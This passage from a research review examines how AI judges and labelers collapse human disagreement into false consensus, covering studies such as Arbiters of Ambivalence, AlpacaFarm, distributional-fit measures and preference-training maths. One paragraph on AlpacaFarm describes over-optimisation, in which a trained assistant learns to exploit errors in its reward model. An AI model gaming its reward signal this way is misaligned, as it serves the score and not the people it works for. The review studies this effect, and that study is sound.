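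A judge can only be in error if the item has a right answer, but scoring against majority labels treats every departure from the majority as an error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges all chose the same answer on 51 items where the human majority chose another. The paper counts the judges as wrong, but on average 35.3% of people had chosen the judges' answer. Where that minority had a sound reading, the judges' unanimity is better described as false consensus than as error.

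Human raters sometimes split because some of them made mistakes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 cases where human and AI majorities disagreed about the intent behind a conversation. Some annotators had chosen a single category when several could apply. AI labels that agree despite such a split are not a false consensus, so the definition of false consensus should cover only splits that would remain after raters corrected their mistakes.

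Psychologists use a similar term, the false consensus effect, for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, found this effect in popular language models. The effect is an error in estimating other people's opinions, but an AI judge can produce a false consensus without estimating anyone's opinion.

### Neutral answers, one-sided verdicts

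Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether a model that treats a question as open still does so when acting as a judge. They collected about 900 questions from ten datasets, covering seven kinds of disagreement, and paired each question with two opposing answers. From the four datasets that included human votes, they kept questions on which people were closely divided, generally those where no more than 70% chose the same answer. For the other six, they selected questions mainly by type. They acknowledge that some of these choices are debatable, such as including the question of whether Adam and Eve really existed.

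The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral 7B in three roles:

- As an answerer, the model responded to the question directly and could say that it was debatable.
- As a judge, it read a case of up to 100 words for each side, written by another copy of the same model. It either compared the two cases, with a tie allowed, or scored each case separately, in which case equal scores counted as neutral.
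- In a debate, two copies argued for three rounds and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie.

The table shows how the share of neutral responses changed, in percentage points, when a model moved from answering to judging. Each range covers the five models.

| Kind of question | Example | Comparing two cases | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal taste | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? | −96 to −72 | −78 to −51 | −58 to −22 |
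| Unsolved problems | Are there parallel universes? | −95 to −78 | −72 to −47 | −85 to −28 |
| Controversies | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? | −96 to −79 | −68 to −46 | −75 to −35 |
| Social norms | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? | −71 to −52 | −51 to +27 | −50 to +6 |
| Moral dilemmas | Should one patient be paralysed to save four others from paralysis? | −69 to −34 | −58 to +13 | −67 to −3 |
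| Causes | Did a man who stopped to help a stranger cause his son's injury in a later crash? | −57 to −10 | −26 to +50 | −42 to −6 |
| Ambiguous stories | Which of two events better explains the ending? | −80 to −8 | −36 to +62 | −72 to +49 |

Every model became less neutral on every kind of question when it compared two cases. The smallest drops don't show balanced judging, because some models were rarely neutral to begin with. The larger Llama model, for example, was neutral on 8% of the ambiguous stories when answering and on none when judging.

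The answerers' neutrality depended partly on the prompt. GPT-4o was much less neutral when the researchers did not offer a neutral option. They also had it judge bare answers, such as "yes" and "no", instead of written cases.

| Neutral responses from GPT-4o | Answering, neutral option offered | Answering, no option offered | Comparing written cases | Comparing bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
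| Personal taste | 97% | 89% | 22% | 99% |
| Debate topics | 94% | 78% | 18% | 98% |
| Questions with conflicting web evidence | 85% | 31% | 3% | 77% |
| Unsolved problems | 80% | 31% | 2% | 84% |
| Moral dilemmas (one of two datasets) | 84% | 30% | 39% | 96% |
| Ambiguous stories | 26% | 8% | 2% | 7% |

On taste and debate topics, GPT-4o was neutral far less often as a judge than as an answerer, whichever way the researchers asked. On the moral dilemmas, it was neutral less often as a judge only when the researchers offered a neutral option. Without that option, it was neutral more often as a judge (39%) than as an answerer (30%).

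### Choosing a side or the better argument

A judge that picks the case for vegetarianism may favour vegetarianism, or it may rate that case as better written. The criteria in the comparison prompt included helpfulness, accuracy and detail, but not which side was right. When asked directly whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o gave a neutral answer. As a judge, it chose the "yes" case in all three runs, and one of its explanations was that this case covered health, the environment and ethics and cited authoritative sources.

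The bare answers were meant to remove differences in quality, and GPT-4o called a tie between them 99% of the time on questions of taste. This is weak evidence that it had no preferred side, because it rated bare answers as very poor and could have tied them for that reason even if it favoured one side. On the ambiguous stories, where naming an event is a complete answer, it picked a winner 93% of the time. The answers gave no argument to assess, so it must have chosen based on their content or their order.

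Radharapu and colleagues also varied which model wrote the debate arguments. GPT-4o called a tie in 33–40% of debates no matter which of the five models was debating, and the other judges' tie rates were similarly stable. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's stance is inherent. But a judge that always favored the more detailed argument would also have a stable tie rate. Their inference would be stronger if the same side kept winning when different models argued for it.

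Later work suggests that AI judges respond to both what an essay argues and how it is written. *Argument Collapse* (2026) tested six automatic evaluators on essays about public debates, and all six tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with rare ones. When a human essay and an AI essay made the same main argument, five of the six preferred the AI's.

When one model writes both cases, one can still be better than the other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a judge rated models' arguments as clearer and more relevant when the models argued against their prior beliefs. Models also do not reliably recognise a strong argument. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that the original study had classed as strong or weak, and most models' responses did not consistently reflect the difference. A judge's criteria can also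 change from one pair of answers to the next. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reduced this by having the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair.

A labeler that judges dilemmas purely on quality can skew training if the better-written answers tend to take the same side. Suppose it labels 100 dilemmas like item C. If the answer favouring the parent is better written in 50 of them, the labels split evenly between the two sides, and the reward model can learn about quality. If that answer is better written in 80, the reward model may learn to reward the position itself, with a score gap of up to ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39. The human votes on item C would produce a gap of only 0.405.

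A more basic limitation is that people in the benchmark voted on the questions themselves and did not compare the written cases. People who disagree about vegetarianism might agree about which of two essays on it is better. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* therefore shows that AI judges take sides on divisive questions, which is not quite the same as false consensus on preference pairs. *Diverging Preferences* gives more direct evidence, because its AI judge picked a winner about as often on severely disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

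### Tests of newer judges

The newest models in the benchmark date from 2024, and later models' direct answers do reflect some human disagreement. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models questions that three people had labeled, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as one of the options. Every model chose that option more often when the people split 2–1 than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three disagreed. This is useful counter-evidence, but the questions offered an explicit way to express doubt, and the benchmark's older models were also fairly neutral when answering directly.

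*JudgeProfile* (2026), which is closer to the labeler's job, compared people's and AI judges' views of the attributes of paired answers, as well as their overall preferences. Most of the pairs were contested, and up to seven people judged each one. The human and AI majorities agreed on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but on only 13 of the 22 overall preferences for which there was a human majority. For one pair of answers about setting a reminder, the human raters agreed completely about the attributes but still split 4–3 over which answer was better. In these selected cases, people and judges evidently saw the same differences but weighed them differently, which looks more like a matter of taste than a failure to recognise quality.

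How closely AI judges agree with people also depends on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five judges and three people scored the same answers to cultural questions. On task quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among the people. On two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66%.

A judge may call more ties because its scoring is coarse, not because it has become better at detecting disagreement. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers often tied. When the researchers had it compare tied pairs whose reference scores differed, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its choices matched the reference. Coarse scoring may also explain some of the ties between separately scored cases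 in the 2025 benchmark.

### What AlpacaFarm found when it trained on one labeler

The studies above examine verdicts, not the assistants that developers might train on them. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared training on human labels with training on AI labels. They wanted to build a cheap simulator in which researchers could test training methods before paying for human labels. They started with a small Llama model and collected preferences on 10,000 prompts from crowdworkers and from simulated raters.

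Their simplest simulated rater was a single GPT-4 prompt with random sampling turned off. It matched the majority of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker, so judged by agreement alone it could replace a person.

The researchers also measured variance, defined as how often a label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source. It was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. If labels split in the same proportions on every pair, those figures would mean a split of about 73/27 for people and about 92/8 for GPT-4.

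This difference affected training. With human labels, raising the reward model's score improved the assistant's win rate at first, then lowered it. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens when the assistant learns to exploit errors in the reward model. When GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the evaluations, the win rate kept rising. A researcher relying on that simulation would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it could with human labels.

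To make the simulation more realistic, Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated raters from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, using different prompts. They told one to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. Variance rose to 0.26. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random. Variance rose to 0.43, and over-optimisation returned.

The over-optimisation came mostly from the random flips. A single GPT-4 prompt with flips produced it, but the 13 raters without flips did not. The researchers chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tried that reproduced the effect, so the match with human data is partly a result of tuning and does not show that human disagreement is mostly random.

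The simulator also discarded a possible sign of real disagreement. ChatGPT sometimes replied, "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences", although the prompt told it to choose. The researchers made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely because they needed replies a program could read as a choice.

The more realistic labels trained a worse assistant. People compared each assistant's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, with these results:

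| Training labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated raters plus random flips | 43% |
| No preference training | 44% |

The gap between 50% and 43% is unlikely to be due to chance, since each win rate has a standard error of a little under two points. Consistent labels clearly worked better than the noisier simulated ones. But consistency cannot be the only thing that matters, because crowdworkers' labels varied more than GPT-4's and still produced the best assistant. That assistant may have done best because crowdworkers also did the evaluating, so it had learned the preferences it was tested on.

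An AI judge with low variance can need fewer labels than people do, but collecting more labels reduces only its noise, not its bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce people's preference on 22 of 23 pairs of systems, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight of them. But the larger Claude Opus did not reliably reproduce the human preference on eight pairs at any sample size tested, because its own preference was too close to even or pointed the other way.

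### Agreement with the majority says little about spread

As with the labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a high agreement rate doesn't show that AI labels preserve any of the disagreement among people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging persuasiveness agreed 56% of the time, while an AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time. The AI judge's rate can be higher because a majority vote is more predictable than one person's vote.

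Even a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators can favour the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated two groups of annotators with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. When agreement among annotators was very low, even a model choosing at random could pass. The paper recommends using the test only above a minimum level of agreement, and using other versions when researchers want to represent each perspective.

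The majority answer can also depend on who was hired. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on MultiPref. On items where the two majorities differed, one current open model matched the crowd 46% of the time and the experts 34%. The same labeler can therefore look more or less accurate depending on which group supplies the reference labels.

Randomly flipping labels restores variance but adds it to the wrong items. Suppose a labeler always picks the majority answer, and a developer flips 25% of its labels at random.

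| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 95/5 | 55/45 | 60/40 | 0.178 |
| One labeler | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 |
| One labeler plus 25% flips | 75/25 | 75/25 | 75/25 | 0.188 |

The average variance is now close to the human figure, but the labels vary far too much on when the Berlin Wall fell and too little on family duty. A reward model fitted to each of the three items would learn the same score gap, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The flips are also equally common in countries X and Y, so they cannot reproduce the 50-point difference between the two countries.

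Varying the prompt may be a better way to find the items that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, for most models, small changes in the prompt altered labels more often on texts where people disagreed. A developer who uses a single fixed prompt, as in AlpacaFarm's simplest simulation, would not see that difference.

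## How closely AI judges reproduce human label distributions

Randomly flipping a quarter of an AI labeler's labels brings their average variance close to that of human labels, but without matching which items people disagree on. A useful test therefore has to compare the labeler with people item by item. The result depends on how researchers measure fit and how they obtain a distribution from the model.

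### Three measures of fit

Let p be the share of raters who chose the first label for an item, and q the share that the AI labeler gives that label.

Variance correlation is the correlation, across items, between the human variance p(1 − p) and the labeler's variance q(1 − q). It is high when the labeler is less certain about the items people disagree on more.

Mean absolute distance is the average of |p − q|. It measures how far the labeler's shares are from the human ones.

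Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, compares both distributions with the one halfway between them. If m is the average of p and q, and H is entropy in bits, then

JSD = H(m) − [H(p) + H(q)] / 2

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, and it works for items with many possible labels. It penalises false certainty more heavily than mean absolute distance does. If people split 55/45 and a labeler gives the majority label a probability of 0.75, the JSD is 0.03. If people split 80/20 and the labeler gives the majority label a probability of 1.00, the JSD is 0.11, although the labeler is off by 20 percentage points in both cases.

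The table applies these measures to three imaginary labelers on items A, B and C, where the human shares are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.60.

| Labeler | Item A | Item B | Item C | Variance correlation | Mean absolute distance | Mean JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label with 25% random flips | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | none, because q never changes | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
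| Sides swapped | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The random flips have the best distance and JSD, but they don't show which items people disagree on. The overconfident labeler scores worse on both measures, yet a developer could use it to decide which items need more human votes. The third labeler has a perfect variance correlation even though it almost always gets the date of the Berlin Wall wrong.

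Small panels also limit the scores any predictor can reach. Suppose half the items in a dataset resemble item A, half resemble item B, and five raters label each one. Even a predictor that knew the true shares would have a variance correlation of only about 0.76 with the observed votes and a mean absolute distance of about 0.13. Real results should be compared with limits like these instead of with a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0.

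### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

Researchers can get a label distribution from a model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible replies, as Bai and colleagues did for *Constitutional AI*, or by running it many times and counting its answers. They can also ask the model what share of people would choose each label, which is called a verbalised distribution. On item C, for example, a model might reply that 60% of people would prefer the first answer.

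A verbalised distribution can be wrong, but it is at least an estimate of how people would label an item, whereas token probabilities and repeated samples describe the model's own choice.

Token probabilities contain more information than the verdict alone. Wang and colleagues averaged the human votes on each pair in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and measured the squared distance between that average and the judge's preference. When GPT-4o scored the answers separately without giving explanations, the squared distance was 0.145 using only its most likely scores and 0.097 using the averages of its full score distributions. These figures correspond to typical gaps of about 38 and 31 percentage points. Part of each gap reflects the small number of human votes, but even with the better method, the judge's preferences differed greatly from the observed vote shares.

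Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that asking a model directly for the distribution of people's opinions worked better than estimating it from token probabilities or repeated samples. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether asking directly also works better than repeated sampling for raters' labels, but did not test token probabilities.

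### Sixty set-ups on five datasets

Ni and colleagues used five datasets, each with two possible labels. One came from HelpSteer2 and recorded which of two chatbot answers raters found more helpful. Another recorded whether posts on the social network Gab were hate speech. The other three recorded whether Reddit comments expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotions, with one dataset for each type. They kept only items with at least four raters. From each dataset they drew 1,000 random items and a separate set of 200 highly divided ones, on which at least two raters, and between a third and a half of all raters, disagreed with the majority.

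The researchers tested models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). At each size they compared a preference-tuned model with a reasoning model, trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. The preference-tuned model answered either directly or after brief reasoning. They also varied whether the prompt included five worked examples and whether they sampled the model or asked for a verbalised distribution. This gives 60 set-ups, though sampling the largest models was too expensive.

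Verbalised distributions usually matched human labels better than sampling did. They had the higher variance correlation in 95% of 120 matched comparisons, and the smaller distance from human shares in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on divided ones. For example, when the 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged random HelpSteer2 pairs without reasoning or examples, its variance correlation was 0.171 with a verbalised distribution and 0.024 with sampling. Its mean distance from human shares was 0.263 with a verbalised distribution and 0.412 with sampling.

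However, the comparison put sampling at a disadvantage, because the prompt asked the model to predict the label that most raters would choose, and the researchers ran that prompt ten times. A model that did this perfectly would give the majority label every time and show no disagreement. The result is still a warning to developers who sample a judge repeatedly to make its verdicts more reliable, but it doesn't show how well sampling would work if the prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly chosen rater. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label, as one would expect from the prompt.

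### Reasoning about a verdict and about a vote

Wang and colleagues found that explaining a choice first made a judge's probabilities more one-sided. In tests by Ni and colleagues, brief reasoning brought a preference-tuned model's verbalised distribution closer to the human shares in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on items that divided raters. These findings are compatible because a model reasoning towards its own verdict has to settle on one answer, while one reasoning about how people would vote can consider why they might disagree.

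The reasoning models did worse on divided items. They came closer to the human shares than the better of the two preference-tuned versions in only 18% of comparisons, though this is a demanding standard because the better version may differ from case to case. On divided items about positive emotions, without worked examples, the average distance from the human shares was 0.260 for reasoning models, 0.237 for preference-tuned models that reasoned briefly and 0.294 for those that answered directly. With examples in the prompt, the reasoning models had the largest average distance on four of the five datasets. Making them reason longer rarely helped.

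To look for an explanation, Ni and colleagues read 40 posts on which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, its preference-tuned counterpart, gave very different predictions. R1 tended to treat the hate speech guidelines as if every rater would apply them in the same way. V3 more often took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. One post accused "the left" of desperation before an election. R1 did not treat the left as a protected group, while V3 reasoned that people on the left might find the post offensive. V3 predicted more disagreement than R1 on 87.5% of the posts. Because the researchers chose posts with sharply different predictions, the sample illustrates a difference in approach but cannot show how common it is.

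On every divided item, the human share is between one third and two thirds, so a program that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 0.167. Nearly every prompted model had a larger average distance than that, so the models were evidently too one-sided on these items. But the program would do badly on ordinary items and could not tell them from divided ones, so a small distance on a set chosen for disagreement is weak evidence that a model can detect disagreement.

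### Small models trained on human votes

Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the share of raters who would choose each label. They used 2,000 training items for hate speech and for emotions, and 1,250 for HelpSteer2. For each measure, the table gives the best result from any prompted model with a verbalised distribution, followed by the result from the better trained model.

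| Dataset | Variance correlation, random items | Distance, random items | Distance, divided items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences (HelpSteer2) | 0.230 / **0.020** | 0.230 / **0.269** | 0.17–0.18 / **0.094** |
| Hate speech | 0.461 / **0.554** | 0.135 / **0.115** | 0.17–0.18 / **0.246** |
| Positive emotions | 0.274 / **0.336** | 0.201 / **0.178** | 0.178 / **0.148** |
| Negative emotions | 0.444 / **0.530** | 0.198 / **0.168** | 0.159 / **0.153** |
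| Ambiguous emotions | 0.183 / **0.289** | 0.230 / **0.186** | 0.156 / **0.138** |

(Trained models are in bold. The two ranges appear because the paper's summary and its detailed results swap the values for these datasets.)

The trained models did better than the prompted ones on all three measures for every kind of emotion, and on two of the three for hate speech. They did so even though the comparison favored the prompted models, whose figures are the best of 30 set-ups, picked after the results were known.

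Chatbot preferences, the labels that matter most for training assistants, are the exception. The trained models had by far the smallest distance on divided pairs, but their variance correlation on random pairs was almost zero. A model that gave nearly every pair a share close to one half would produce the same pattern. A developer who looked only at divided pairs would therefore choose a trained model, even though it could not tell which pairs were likely to divide people. The best prompted model was slightly better at this, with a correlation of 0.230. Other ways of training on human votes may do better.

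Across the prompted set-ups, increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more consistently than predictions of disagreement. For example, when models labeled negative emotions directly and without worked examples, a 32-billion-parameter model had a variance correlation of 0.444, while the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 had only 0.208. Adding worked examples usually improved results on hate speech, but on HelpSteer2 it increased the distance from human label shares in every comparison.

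### Newer models and emotion labels

The models that Ni and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how the leading systems of late 2026 would perform. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are the small, cheap members of their families. It also tested two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

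The researchers used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five raters who could choose from 27 emotions and "neutral". They asked each model which emotions a comment expressed, 40 times per comment, with different amounts of sampling randomness. They compared the resulting distributions with the human ones. Their second measure resembles variance correlation, but it ranks the comments by the entropy of their human labels and of the model's labels, and compares the two rankings. The table includes RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human emotion labels.

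| Model | Mean JSD from human labels | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, trained on human labels | 0.299 | 0.471 |

The models' uncertainty rose with human disagreement, but only slightly, and the two newer models were no better at this than the open ones. RoBERTa did about twice as well, although its lead may be somewhat inflated because its training data came from the same collection of comments.

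Some of the JSD has causes other than a failure to reproduce disagreement. Even on comments where all the raters chose the same emotion, the untrained models' average JSD was between 0.31 and 0.56, and they often chose emotions that no rater had chosen. Three of the four models labeled comments as disapproving far more often than people did.

Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, helped some models much more than others. An increase from 0 to 1 lowered Qwen3's JSD from 0.547 to 0.454 and raised its entropy correlation from 0.114 to 0.210. Llama and Claude also improved on both measures, while GPT-5.4-mini's JSD fell only from 0.575 to 0.554 and its entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21. At a temperature of 1, all four models had entropy correlations of about 0.2, so even those that improved most were only weak predictors of which comments people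 disagreed about.

The models did best on emotions that people name outright. For gratitude, which often comes with the word "thanks", the correlation between the share of people who chose the label and the share of model answers that gave it was 0.63 to 0.76. For approval, which a reader more often has to infer from context, it was only 0.10 to 0.15. Testing on easy categories could therefore mislead a developer.

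Inoshita and colleagues argue that Qwen3's low JSD comes from cautious answers instead of a better grasp of human disagreement. The evidence from the Reddit comments is mixed. Qwen3 overused the "neutral" label, but it had the highest entropy correlation of the four untrained models. A second dataset, in which people rated the pleasantness, excitement and sense of control that sentences made them feel on scales from 1 to 5, supports the argument better. Qwen3 had the smallest average error, 0.412 points compared with 0.512 for GPT-5.4-mini. But its ratings correlated less closely with people's (0.486 for pleasantness, compared with 0.669 for GPT-5.4-mini). Qwen3's ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, where large errors are rare.

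These results come from sampling alone. The newer models might have come closer to human shares if the researchers had asked them how people would split, since verbalised distributions did much better in the earlier tests.

### Where raters agree and where they do not

Most validation studies measure how often a judge matches the most common human label. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports this rate separately for different levels of human agreement. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations that professional writers composed. Five raters judged how closely a candidate reply, usually from a model, matched the writer's own next line. The main scale for similarity of content ran from 1 to 5, and all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the items.

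| Level of human agreement | Raters' agreement with the winning score | AI judge, 1-to-5 scale | AI judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning score had two votes of five | 47% | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four votes | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five votes | 100% | 63% | 93% |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a sign of a difficult item. The pattern is not evidence that the judge shares people's uncertainty. A judge that drew its scores in the same proportions as people would match the raters' most common score as often as the raters do, including every time they were unanimous. On the five-point scale, this judge matched it less often at every level of rater agreement. The yes-or-no judge has higher figures partly because matching by chance is easier with only two options.

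The table shows that a judge's measured accuracy depends on how many contested items the test contains. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human votes were unanimous. This is a reasonable way to test whether a judge can recognise a clear winner, but a developer who used such a figure to justify replacing raters on all items would be relying on results from the items where judges tend to do best.

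### When one rater would accept two answers

An AI judge can match human label distributions exactly and still differ from the human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines rating indeterminacy, which occurs when a rater thinks more than one label is reasonable but has to choose one. The Malaysian participants in the study by Chua and colleagues faced this when they found several answers acceptable.

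Suppose 60% of raters label a comment toxic and 40% label it not toxic. Each rater may accept only the label they chose. Alternatively, 20% may accept only "toxic", while the other 80% accept either label and choose at random. Half of that 80% will say "toxic", which again produces a 60/40 split. In the first case, 60% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, and in the second, all of them do. A website that removes comments when at least 70% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

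Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the options cover every combination of labels a rater might accept. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option would be enough if the instructions told raters to choose it whenever both answers were reasonable. Without such an option, a judge could have a JSD of zero and still disagree with people about which labels are acceptable.

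To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model for a single label and for all the labels it considered reasonable. The models differed greatly in how they picked a single label when more than one seemed reasonable. On a task about the fluency of summaries, a model that chose the negative label also accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

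Choosing an AI judge by how well it agrees with raters who were forced to pick one label could select a poor judge. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by that method and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. When the researchers compared the full sets of labels that raters found acceptable, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. Among the measures that use forced choices, one that compares whole distributions generally worked best. Those based on the majority label did poorly even when few raters were undecided.

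Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human ratings because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed different rates at which people would accept a second label, using the range they had found among the models. The 30% figure is therefore how large the error could be if people behaved as assumed, not how large it usually is. A developer could find out how people actually respond by collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the simulations, 100 items were enough to select judges almost as well as with the full sets of ratings for every item.

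### What the alternative annotator test licenses

A developer might also use a formal test to decide whether a model can replace raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, calculate what share of the remaining raters agree with the model, and what share agree with the rater who was left out.
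3. Count how often the model does at least as well as that rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract an allowance from the rater's figure, because human labels cost more, and test whether the model's figure is significantly higher.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompt. If a developer wants one label per item and treats the raters' shared judgment as the target, a pass is good evidence that the model can do the work of a typical rater.

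The score in step 2 is highest when the model picks the majority label, so a labeler scores best by never showing disagreement. Doing well on the test is therefore not evidence that the model's labels vary as people's do. The table shows the calculation for a large set of items like item C.

| Labeler and raters | Labeler at least as good as the rater | Rater at least as good as the labeler |
|---|---|---|
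| Always picks the first answer, all raters | 100% | 60% |
| Picks the first answer 60% of the time, all raters | 76% | 76% |
| Always picks the first answer, country X only | 100% | 85% |
| Always picks the first answer, country Y only | 35% | 100% |

The labeler that produces a false consensus easily beats a typical rater, while the one that reproduces the human split only ties with a typical rater and can pass only because of the allowance for cost.

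*AltRA-Test*, a later version of the method with the same priority, replaces one human label per item with the model's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, it reports a pass in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. In many of those cases, agreement rose once the model joined the panel. The increase is welcome if the human disagreement was error, but it could also mean that the model replaced minority views with the majority's.

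Both papers offer variants for researchers who want to preserve different views. One variant in *AltRA-Test* runs the test separately within each group of raters. On item C, this would expose the problem, because a labeler that always favours the duty to a parent would pass in country X and fail in country Y.

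## Narrower opinions in preference-tuned models than in base models

A labeler that always favours the duty to a parent on item C may do so because of its own training. Most AI labelers are preference-tuned models, which developers trained to be good assistants before using them as judges. If preference training narrows the range of opinions a model gives, it will also narrow the model's labels and the opinions of any model trained on them.

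### How training turns 60/40 into 98/2

Suppose an assistant can give only two answers to item C. Let s be the probability that it gives the first answer before training, π the probability afterwards, and d the first answer's lead in the reward model's scores. Training maximises

πd − β[π ln(π/s) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − s))]

The first term rewards the assistant for giving the higher-scoring answer. The part in square brackets measures how far the assistant has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that drift counts. At the best value of π, the slope is zero, which gives

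π/(1 − π) = s/(1 − s) × e^(d/β)

With more than two answers, each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β).

The 60/40 vote on item C has odds of 1.5 to 1, which correspond to a Bradley-Terry gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the assistant starts at 50/50, training therefore raises those odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives the first answer about 98% of the time.

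| Starting at 50/50 | Human votes | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 95/5 | 95/5 | 99.7/0.3 | almost 100/0 |
| Item B | 55/45 | 55/45 | 60/40 | 88/12 |
| Item C | 60/40 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 98/2 |

Only β = 1 reproduces the votes. A smaller β is good for item A, where the minority was wrong, but it affects the minority on item C in the same way.

The effect could also build up from one model to the next. Suppose the trained assistant becomes a labeler and chooses each answer as often as it would have written it. Its soft label for item C is 0.98, which gives the next reward model a gap of about 4.05, ten times the original. A second round of training with β = 0.1 would leave the second answer, which the 40% minority preferred, with practically no chance of being written. This assumes that a model judges as it writes, which may not be true.

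### When the starting model already leans one way

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that even β = 1 reproduces the votes only if the starting model gives both answers equally often. Otherwise, the trained model keeps some of the starting model's lean, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. For item C, the formula gives these results:

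| Starting model | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 20/80 | 27/73 | 94/6 |
| 1/99 | 1.5/98.5 | 37/63 |

In the bottom row, the assistant mostly gives the minority's preferred answer at both values of β. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model never gives an answer and no reward can make the tuned model give it. The 98/2 result comes from a small β rather than an extreme starting model.

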